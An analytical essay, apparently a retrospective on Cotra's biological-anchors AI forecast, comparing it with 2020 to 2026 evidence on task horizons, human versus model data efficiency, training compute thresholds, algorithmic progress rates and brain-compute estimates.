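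The growth rate of time horizons is better supported than their length. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies a similar method to a different set of machine-learning tasks, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, or about 146 days. But its horizons are much longer, at 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A forecast based on when models reach a particular horizon will therefore give a different date for each benchmark, even if horizons grow at the same rate on both.

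It is also unclear how well the tasks represent real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He also lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task automatically, no task involves dealing with other agents, and a mistake has severe consequences in only a few. None of this would matter much to the growth rate if performance on messier work improved equally fast.

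Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it doesn't. He uses data that OpenAI published on its own research, and finds that the length of real tasks its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, but these are the tasks that matter for the research feedback in Davidson's model. If Naam is right, the dates in the table are too early for that kind of work.

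## 2020 to 2026: How much data people and models need to learn

Cotra multiplied the brain's lifetime compute by 1,000 mainly because models need so much more experience than people do. How much that adds to the total depends on how much computation goes into each word:

model's compute ÷ brain's compute = (model's words ÷ person's words) × (model's FLOP per word ÷ brain's FLOP per word)

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 1,500 times the 200 million words a person may hear by age 20, if we count a token as a word. But its training used only about 10^12 FLOP per token. A brain that performs 10^24 FLOP while hearing those words performs 5 × 10^15 FLOP per word, nearly 5,000 times as much. Training GPT-3 therefore used about a third of a brain's lifetime compute. With the same data and the brain's compute per word, it would have used 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, close to Cotra's median.

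### Counting the words

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated how much language people hear. Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, put the upper bound at about a million words a month and the lower bound, for children who hear little speech, at about 100,000. The row for age 13 below applies the same monthly rates:

| Age | Lower bound | Upper bound |
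|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 million words | 60 million |
| 13 | 16 million | 160 million |
| 20 | 30 million | 200 million, or 400 million with a lot of reading |

Chinchilla was trained on about a trillion tokens. That is 2,500 times as much language as a well-read 20-year-old has heard and read, and 170,000 times as much as a five-year-old who has heard little speech. Even that five-year-old can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

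Training sets have grown since then. Frank (2025), in *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, puts the gap at no less than three to four orders of magnitude, and sometimes six. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, estimates that people take in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens uses 150,000 times as many as a person.

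These ratios overstate how much data a model needs. Developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that are optimal under Chinchilla's scaling law. Frontier models also learn far more law, medicine, programming and foreign languages than any person has time to learn. So the gap between models and people may have widened since 2023 without models becoming any worse at learning.

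### Whether words are the right unit

Children also see, touch and move things. Dwarkesh puts a person's sensory experience by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the figure is 100 billion, the model trained on 30 trillion tokens used only 300 times as much data as a person. Cotra's subjective seconds give a third answer, 10,000 times as much, because reading 30 trillion tokens at three a second would take 10,000 lifetimes.

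Dwarkesh doubts that the sensory data explains much, since blind and deaf people are as intelligent as other people. This shows that people can do without sight or hearing, but a blind child still gets data from hearing and touch. Dwarkesh also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That is doubtful, because a child in a signing family can watch people sign all day.

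Researchers have tested this more directly with cameras worn by babies. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*, one team trained a model on 61 hours of video from a boy called Sam, recorded when he was six to 25 months old. The footage covered about 1% of his waking hours and contained around 250,000 words. The model learned to recognise simple things such as a ball, which suggests learning some words doesn't require innate knowledge of them.

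DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* reports on a later test, EgoBabyVLM, a challenge from Meta and several universities that uses about 1,000 hours of such footage. Leading models did worse than expected on these messy recordings. Learning as a child does may require the kind of data a child gets, but current methods don't produce a child's abilities from it.

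### BabyLM

A fairer comparison gives models and people the same amount of language. In the BabyLM challenge, held every year since 2023, teams train a model on at most 10 million words or at most 100 million, which is within Frank's range for a 13-year-old. The standard text includes speech to children, children's stories and film subtitles. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes the challenge as a community effort to close the gap in data efficiency.

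GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones, won in 2024. More passes through the data also improved scores that year, which favoured teams with more computing power. The organisers therefore limited training in the 2025 round to the equivalent of ten passes (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). They gave separate prizes for language tasks and for human-likeness, which includes how well a model predicts people's reading times and the ages at which children learn words.

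| Words allowed | Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Simple-Diffusion, task winner | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| 100 million | CLASS-IT, human-likeness winner | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| 100 million | GPT-BERT, version with the best task score | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| 10 million | AMLM-Hard-Decay, task winner | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| 10 million | MoEP, human-likeness winner | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| 10 million | GPT-BERT, version with the best task score | 57.3 | 13.4 |

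Neither winner beat the previous year's method on language tasks when trained on 100 million words. With 10 million, AMLM-Hard-Decay beat that method by one point because it focused on hidden words that were hard for the model to predict. Ordering the training material from easy to hard was again the most popular approach, but it was not among the most effective.

How the models compare with people depends on the test. On BLiMP, which asks which of two nearly identical sentences is grammatical, some matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, all of them scored below people. One paper at the workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) concluded from the first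 round that a human amount of text is enough to learn robust grammatical generalisations, though the models don't yet learn them in a humanlike way.

BabyLM's models use very little compute. The larger GPT-BERT has 120 million parameters and trained on about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats:

6 × (1.2 × 10^8) × (1.6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

That is about a millionth of a brain's lifetime compute. The results therefore leave open how much a network trained with 10^24 FLOP could learn from as many words as a child encounters.

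*BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) announced the current round in February, and BabyLM has added a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Spending compute to save data

Other researchers have used more compute on scarce data. Training on a small text many times normally stops helping once the model starts to memorise it. Kim and colleagues worked with 200 million tokens and delayed memorisation with a penalty on large parameters up to 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so the averaged predictions are better than those of any single model. They then applied ensembling to an already trained Llama model to improve its mathematics.

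Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a contest to get the best predictions from 100 million tokens with no limit on compute, also led to the use of ensembles. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had another model write explanations linking each part of a document to the next, and inserted them into the text.

The compute figures below are rough estimates from the sizes of the models. They compare each method with standard training that reaches the same performance on more data:

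| Method | Real data | Times less data | Times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five models | 200 million tokens | 3.75 | 6 to 50 |
| Q Labs' ensemble | 100 million tokens | 10 | At least 36 |
| Inserted explanations | 200 million tokens | 1.8 | At least 3 |
| Ensemble for mathematics | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 | About 1, with four passes |

The first row assumes that the standard model has 600 million parameters and is trained for one to eight passes over its data. Kim and colleagues estimate that the saving would reach 5.17 times with unlimited compute. In the second row, even one pass with Q Labs' 18 billion parameters takes 36 times as much compute as training a model of the size Chinchilla recommends on a billion tokens.

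The third row doesn't count the text used to train Llama 3.1 8B, the model that wrote the explanations. Counting it would eliminate the saving. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work when the explanations come from a model trained on the same data as the student, but they didn't have enough compute to try it.

The mathematics result may overstate how much data was saved. Four models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.4% on average, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. If each of the four made four passes over the data, together they processed 64 billion tokens, so they may have needed no more compute than the single model. But the single model used the settings from an earlier paper. On the smaller dataset, changing just the batch size (the number of examples per update) raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so a better-tuned single model might have needed far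 fewer than 73 billion tokens.

Making models larger would not close the gap either. Dwarkesh argues from Chinchilla's scaling law that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. When a developer divides compute efficiently between size and data, the law's size term is 0.28 ÷ 0.34 of its data term. An infinite model removes the size term, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its former value without raising the loss:

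1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5 times less data

This limit doesn't cover ensembles or repeated passes, because the law leaves them out. Still, the measured savings range from about twofold to 18-fold, and the gap in words between people and models is at least a thousandfold.

Models can sometimes learn from less data without using more compute. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) tests networks that run the same layers twice for each token. This takes more compute per token, but in models of about a billion parameters it reduced the data needed by enough to lower the total compute. The models in the comparison were trained on far more text than is efficient for their size, so the saving may not carry over to other training runs.

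For the lifetime anchor, total training compute matters more than the saving in data, because the inefficiency factor falls only when total compute falls. A method that uses ten times less data but 36 times more compute is closer to a person in how much data it needs, but it has a higher inefficiency factor.

### Inherited priors or a better algorithm

Frank suggested three reasons why children need so little language: what evolution built into the brain, the richness of their senses, and conversation with people who adapt to them. BabyLM tested a simple form of conversation by letting models learn from a larger model's feedback. These models generally did worse than models that learned from text alone, though scores from Llama are a poor approximation of conversation with a parent.

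Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, attribute the gap to priors, the expectations a learner has before it gets any data. They trained a 300-million-parameter model entirely on artificial sequences. Each came from a new random program, so the model could predict a sequence only by working out its pattern from the part it had already seen. They then fixed the model's parameters and gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages. Its uncertainty about the next byte started at eight bits, no better than chance, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes.

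A million bytes of English is roughly 170,000 words, less than a week's worth at Frank's upper bound. But predicting bytes is much easier than understanding language. On computer code, the model needed 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for PPMd, a conventional compression program with no training. The artificial sequences also depended partly on real language, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the generator's settings by how well the model then did on natural text.

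*Model Connectomes* (Kotar and Tuckute, 2025) imitated evolution more directly. Its model inherited a pattern of connections from an earlier stage of training, then learned from 100 million tokens. It did as well as or better than two similar models that inherited no such pattern. This result gives some support for priors but falls far short of a thousandfold saving.

Dwarkesh concludes from the small size of the genome that evolution supplied good settings and objectives for learning. He also points out that even an extensively trained model needs huge amounts of practice for each new skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience as practice. People did not evolve to drive or program, so evolved knowledge specific to language can't explain this difference.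 Evolution could still have prepared them to judge distances and predict how things move.

The two explanations overlap, because a learning algorithm can be inherited. Either way, as Cotra argued about meta-learning, the inefficiency factor stays low only if researchers can obtain what evolution supplied without much extra training. Training on the artificial sequences took about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a lifetime's computation, but the resulting model could only predict bytes. Learning priors for everything a child can learn might take vastly more compute.

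An algorithm that learned from as few words as a person does, and used as much compute per word as the brain, would bring the factor down to 1. If it used GPT-3's compute per word instead, it would need only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The ensembles are a reason to doubt that an algorithm can combine so little data with so little compute per word, because they needed less data by using more compute on each piece of it, and the brain may do the same.

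### Learning within a prompt

A trained model can also learn from a few examples or instructions in its prompt, without changing its parameters. This kind of sample efficiency is separate from sample efficiency in training. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models couldn't reliably learn from their prompts. They cite earlier work showing that the necessary mechanisms appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at least 12 times the number of words a person hears by age 20. This fits Cotra's expectations about meta-learning.

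*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) compared this ability in people and models. Eight students and several models played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions and could use what they learned in earlier rounds. All eight students had a higher total score than the best model, a version of Claude. Eight people is a small sample, and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025.

Learning within a prompt takes compute when the model runs but adds nothing to its training compute. A model might therefore learn a new job as fast as a person does, even if its training had used thousands of lifetimes of data. Kokotajlo's imagined sceptic thought transformative AI would have to learn new jobs that fast.

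## 2020 to 2026: What happened as training runs passed the brain's figure

When Cotra circulated her draft in July 2020, the largest language model was GPT-3, which was trained with about a third of a brain's lifetime compute. Less than five years later, xAI released a model trained with 460 times a brain's lifetime compute, and developers have since built better models using less compute than that.

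### The first runs above 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

| Threshold | First run clearly above it | Training compute | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | PaLM (Google, April 2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | Explain jokes; solve 58% of a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren |
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Score 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge |
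| 10^26 FLOP | Grok-3 (xAI, February 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Score 93% on a 2025 competition for strong high-school mathematicians, given 64 attempts at each problem and taking the commonest answer |

The date for 10^24 is debatable because Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in October 2021, came just short of it. The model had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The other two dates come from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

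The compute figures are estimates. Epoch AI prefers to calculate them from a model's size and data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. When developers publish neither, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

GPT-4 was trained with about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and the difference was obvious to people who used both. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason productively in writing before it answered.

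None of these models was transformative. Carlsmith's highest plausible speed for the brain, 10^17 FLOP/s, puts a lifetime at 10^26 FLOP, and Grok-3's training used more than that. So the deep learning of early 2025, at least as xAI practised it, needed more than one lifetime of compute to produce transformative AI, for any brain speed in Carlsmith's range. Epoch AI had found more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, so the shortfall was not limited to one training recipe.

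Larger training runs also stopped reliably producing the best model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4, but many people found the model disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

### Frontier models that used less than 10^26 FLOP

In May 2025, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 suggests that the frontier advanced largely without training runs of that size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the post states that Anthropic trained most of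 the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that many used far less.

backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing tasks well. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

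Outsiders had guessed too high. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and after the announcement lowered the guess to about 450 billion parameters in use for each token and 60 training tokens per parameter. If that is right, the training compute splits up like this:

experience = 60 × 4.5 × 10^11 = 2.7 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 9,000 lifetimes of reading

compute = 6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 3 tokens per second ≈ 8 × 10^12 FLOP per subjective second

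total = 9,000 × (8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^15) ≈ 70 lifetimes of brain compute

Such a model gets thousands of times more experience than a person and uses less than a hundredth of the brain's computation on each second of experience. Cotra had considered a small model with a great deal of experience and thought it unlikely to do transformative work. The median of her projection for the lifetime anchor never fell below 10^26 FLOP, even in 2100. Most of 2026's Claude models were trained with less compute than that, so their abilities are a useful check on her projection.

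Some of those abilities are in advanced mathematics. Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Kaplan's statement doesn't list models, though, so it can't establish that the model used for this proof was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

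Exame also reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development in August, according to the company's own experimental index. "Leading" means that Claude could carry out most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's investigation at the company found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. As long as models need people for these contributions, they are unlikely to cause the growth that Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires.

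Counting only the final training run also leaves out most of the compute a developer buys. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At October 2026 rental prices, 10^26 FLOP costs $200 million to $600 million, or at most 6% of that quarter's spending. The rest has to cover serving customers, experiments and other uses. The lifetime anchor leaves out the experiments needed to find a good training recipe, just as it leaves out the evolution that produced the brain.

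### The forecasting error

Cotra's date was too late mainly because she expected algorithms to improve slowly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarises her rates, which differed between hypotheses, as about 30% a year. The physical figure in the forecast column below is what remains after dividing the total by 1.3:

| Growth each year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
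| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference. Part of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither Cotra nor Davidson modelled.

Her adjustment to the evidence explains only about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. She started from a 16-month halving time, which is equivalent to an improvement of 1.7 times a year, and lengthened it. Her other sources didn't point to a threefold rate either. Software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time every 13 months, and Paul Christiano read an older survey of six fields as showing halvings every 13 to 36 months. Even a 13-month halving time is equivalent to only 1.9 times a year.

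Alexander argues that the rate depends on how difficult the task is. By 2020 researchers had found most of the easy ways to match AlexNet, an eight-year-old classifier, with less compute, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve. He reports that later studies found rates differing by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that the model used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the halving time of compute prices. Using ranges instead would have put more probability on early dates. Cotra's forecast gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as those typically forecast today.

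### Crox's rerun

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model, which shares many of Cotra's inputs, against what had happened since 2020. Crox replaced the old growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and its projections of what companies planned to do. This moved the model's date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. From GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to Davidson's best guess of 10^36 is about 12.5 orders of magnitude:

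12.5 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or about 2043

12.5 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years, or about 2032

The full model also includes delays and help from AI in research, so the match is partly luck. But it does show that Crox's rerun corrected the rate of progress and kept the original compute requirement of 10^36 FLOP. The new date is therefore no more reliable than that requirement, which nobody has tested.

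Applying the same correction to the lifetime anchor moves its even-odds date from about 2028 to late 2024, and no transformative model had appeared by then. The anchor's median for 2020, after Cotra's market discount, was 10^28 FLOP, 4.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. At the measured growth rate of 10.7 times a year, developers would have covered that gap in a little over four years.

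### What 10^26 FLOP would have been worth in 2020

Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms. To compare a recent run with them, one multiplies its compute by the algorithmic gain since then:

2020 equivalent = physical FLOP × (yearly gain)^(years since 2020)

The answer depends on the yearly gain. Besides Cotra's 1.3 and the measured 3, there is a newer estimate of 6, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Counting from July 2020:

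| Training run | Physical FLOP | At 1.3 times a year | At 3 times | At 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |
| Grok-3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^30 |
| A run of 10^26 in mid-2026 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^30 |

Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor was 10^27 FLOP before the discount, and her median for the short-horizon hypothesis was about 10^31. If algorithms have improved at her slow rate since 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to half the lifetime median. If they have improved threefold a year, the run is equivalent to 70 times the lifetime median but less than a hundredth of the short-horizon median. If they have improved sixfold a year, it is equivalent to about half the short-horizon median.

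Grok-3 exceeds the lifetime median at all three rates of progress, but whether developers have come close to the short-horizon median depends on which rate is right. Over six years, threefold and sixfold annual progress differ by a factor of 64.

### How Ho and colleagues got sixfold, and how far to trust it

Models master benchmarks within a few years, so no single benchmark can measure progress over the whole period. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 38 of them. They assumed that each model has a single level of capability, that each benchmark has a single level of difficulty, and that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. They fitted this curve to 1,324 scores to place 179 models on one scale.

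They then looked at families of models that share a training recipe, where more compute is the main reason for a higher score:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

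e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on k, and three model families are very little data. Llama 1 gives a rate of five times a year, Llama 2 gives four and Llama 3.1 gives twenty. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no progress to 50 times a year. Over six years, that range would make 10^26 FLOP equivalent to anything from 10^26 to about 10^36 FLOP, which spans the medians of most of Cotra's hypotheses.

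The method can also count extra compute used to run a model as better algorithms. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which spends additional computation on each answer. The training total doesn't include that computation, so the improvement shows up in b. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason.

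The history looks very different when measured by a model's loss at the end of pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that this loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from reasoning. According to figures that IT之家 takes from Kaplan's post, GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149).

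More recently the two measures have diverged in the opposite direction. Radar Digital cites a METR estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capability. There may therefore be no single rate of algorithmic progress to use in the conversion.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

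The conversion also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of 10. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

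Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the run. They compared the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. When they extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data explained 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

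The extension is a long one. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. But if the pattern holds, it matters a great deal for a conversion to 2020, because the Transformer dates from 2017. Anyone who measures progress from an LSTM counts a large gain that developers already had when Cotra wrote:

3,360 (all gains they could account for) ÷ 352 (from LSTM to an early Transformer) ≈ 10

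The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues included cut the compute needed about tenfold by 2023, relative to an early Transformer balanced as OpenAI recommended in 2020. Over those three years, the threefold yearly rate would give a 27-fold reduction, and the sixfold rate a 216-fold one. Their tenfold figure leaves out better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, because the estimates for these are so uncertain. Including the highest estimates would raise it to nearly fiftyfold. The threefold rate is consistent with that, but the sixfold rate looks too high for pretraining alone.

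In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers how fast AI could improve with a fixed stock of chips, and thinks the distortion is small when a company compares one year's algorithms with the next. In an example with invented numbers, a company's 2026 methods look about three times as efficient as its 2025 methods when measured on its larger 2026 run, and 2.5 times as efficient when compute is held at the 2025 level. But the conversion to 2020 multiplies six years of gains together, which gives a factor of 729 at three times a year and 244 at 2.5 times a year.

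Nobody has trained a model at the upper end, 7 × 10^28 FLOP, using 2020's methods, and more compute might have stopped improving models built with them well before that point. If so, no amount of compute would have let 2020's methods match a recent model, as in Christiano's chess example.

### How forecasters changed their dates

In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to 2040. Alexander supposes it is earlier now, and says forecasts in the current debate range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expect deep learning to fail. Cotra has since joined METR. In November 2026, after reading her colleagues' report on Anthropic and the company's safety policy, she wrote that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

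People who follow the field closely still underestimated its speed in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, well below the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the doubling in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, in which case the doubling is a one-off gain rather than the start of a feedback loop. METR had internal data and interviews that outsiders lack, but Anthropic redacted much of that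 evidence, so readers can't easily rule this explanation out.

The choice matters for anyone extending the conversion beyond 2026, because if AI is already speeding up AI research, even a rate of six times a year could soon be too low.

### What the runs have tested

The record counts against the lifetime anchor as a claim about the deep learning of 2020, but only moderately. Cotra's distribution was so wide that slightly more than half of its probability, after the discount, lies below 7 × 10^28 FLOP. If runs equivalent to that much compute haven't produced a transformative model, the anchor loses slightly more than half its weight:

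0.05 × 0.45 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.45) ≈ 2.3%

This calculation uses the threefold rate and treats her other hypotheses as unaffected. It also assumes that developers used the compute well, which is doubtful for any particular run. A loss of this size would hardly change her overall forecast.

The runs also provide evidence about the higher anchors. Alexander thinks METR's measurements rule out the short-horizon hypothesis, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and the economy hasn't been transformed. But METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a learner waits for feedback during training. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, and models that got most of their knowledge this way can now complete software tasks that take people many hours. This suggests that training with short feedback achieves more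 than Cotra feared, though developers also add reinforcement learning on longer tasks, which weakens this evidence. At the threefold rate, these models still used about 400,000 times less compute than her median for the medium-horizon hypothesis.

These training runs don't test Byrnes's claim. The models that passed 10^24 FLOP are small compared with a brain, learned from thousands of lifetimes of text, and use the kind of algorithm that Byrnes supposes the brain doesn't. No developer has announced an experiment with a learner that uses the brain's 10^15 FLOP per subjective second and gets only 10^9 seconds of experience. Grok-3's training used 460 times the compute that this experiment would need.

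## 2023 to 2026: The search for brain-like learning algorithms and what they might cost

If Byrnes is right, an experiment with a brain-like learner would need far less compute than Grok-3 used. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimated what it would take to run an AGI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave a 75% chance that one 2023 gaming PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a 2033 gaming PC could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. Both figures assume that people have spent about three years making the system efficient since learning how to build it.

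### Running a human-level AI on one graphics card

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and chooses low values. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15 because the higher count seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk, and because many neurons have fewer synapses than the large cortical cells. At that count, signals cross synapses 10^13 to 10^14 times a second. He thinks one FLOP per signal is enough, partly because one model of cortical neurons uses little more than logical ANDs and ORs. The total is at most 10^14 FLOP/s, which is a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate and close to the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s of an RTX 4090 graphics card. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3,000 times higher, even though it was for a less demanding kind of AGI.

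He would also divide the total by perhaps 100 to account for the saving he had described in 2021 from programming the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. He admits that he doesn't justify this number. In December 2025 he illustrated the saving with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful software copy needed a 3-gigahertz PC, but good-enough copies had run in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs, whose clocks were 120 times slower. Even the good-enough copies needed a clock eight times faster than the console's. The example supports leaving out unnecessary detail, but it doesn't show that a copy can use less computation than the original.

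His count also leaves out the computation needed to decide when neurons fire, which takes 10^15 FLOP/s with Carlsmith's default neuron model. To stay within the card's compute budget, a program would have to simulate each neuron with about as little computation as a simple deep learning unit takes, or replace whole groups of neurons with something simpler. Byrnes expects the latter, and suggests that a minicolumn, a cluster of about 100 closely connected cortical neurons, may turn out to be a single unit in the program.

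### Memory and Cannell's objection

An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. At one byte each, 10^14 synapses would need 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times as much. Byrnes argues that an adult brain stores far less than that. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and contains 100 times more information than any person has about the same subjects, from grammar to celebrity gossip. A person would then need 1 gigabyte for that kind of knowledge, which he thinks takes up about a tenth of the cortex:

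100 GB ÷ 100 × 10 = 10 GB

The card can read 10^12 bytes a second, so it could go through all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

This works out to about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests that the brain needs so many synapses because they compute as well as store information. If 1,000 different calculations use the same fact, the brain may need 1,000 synapses for it.

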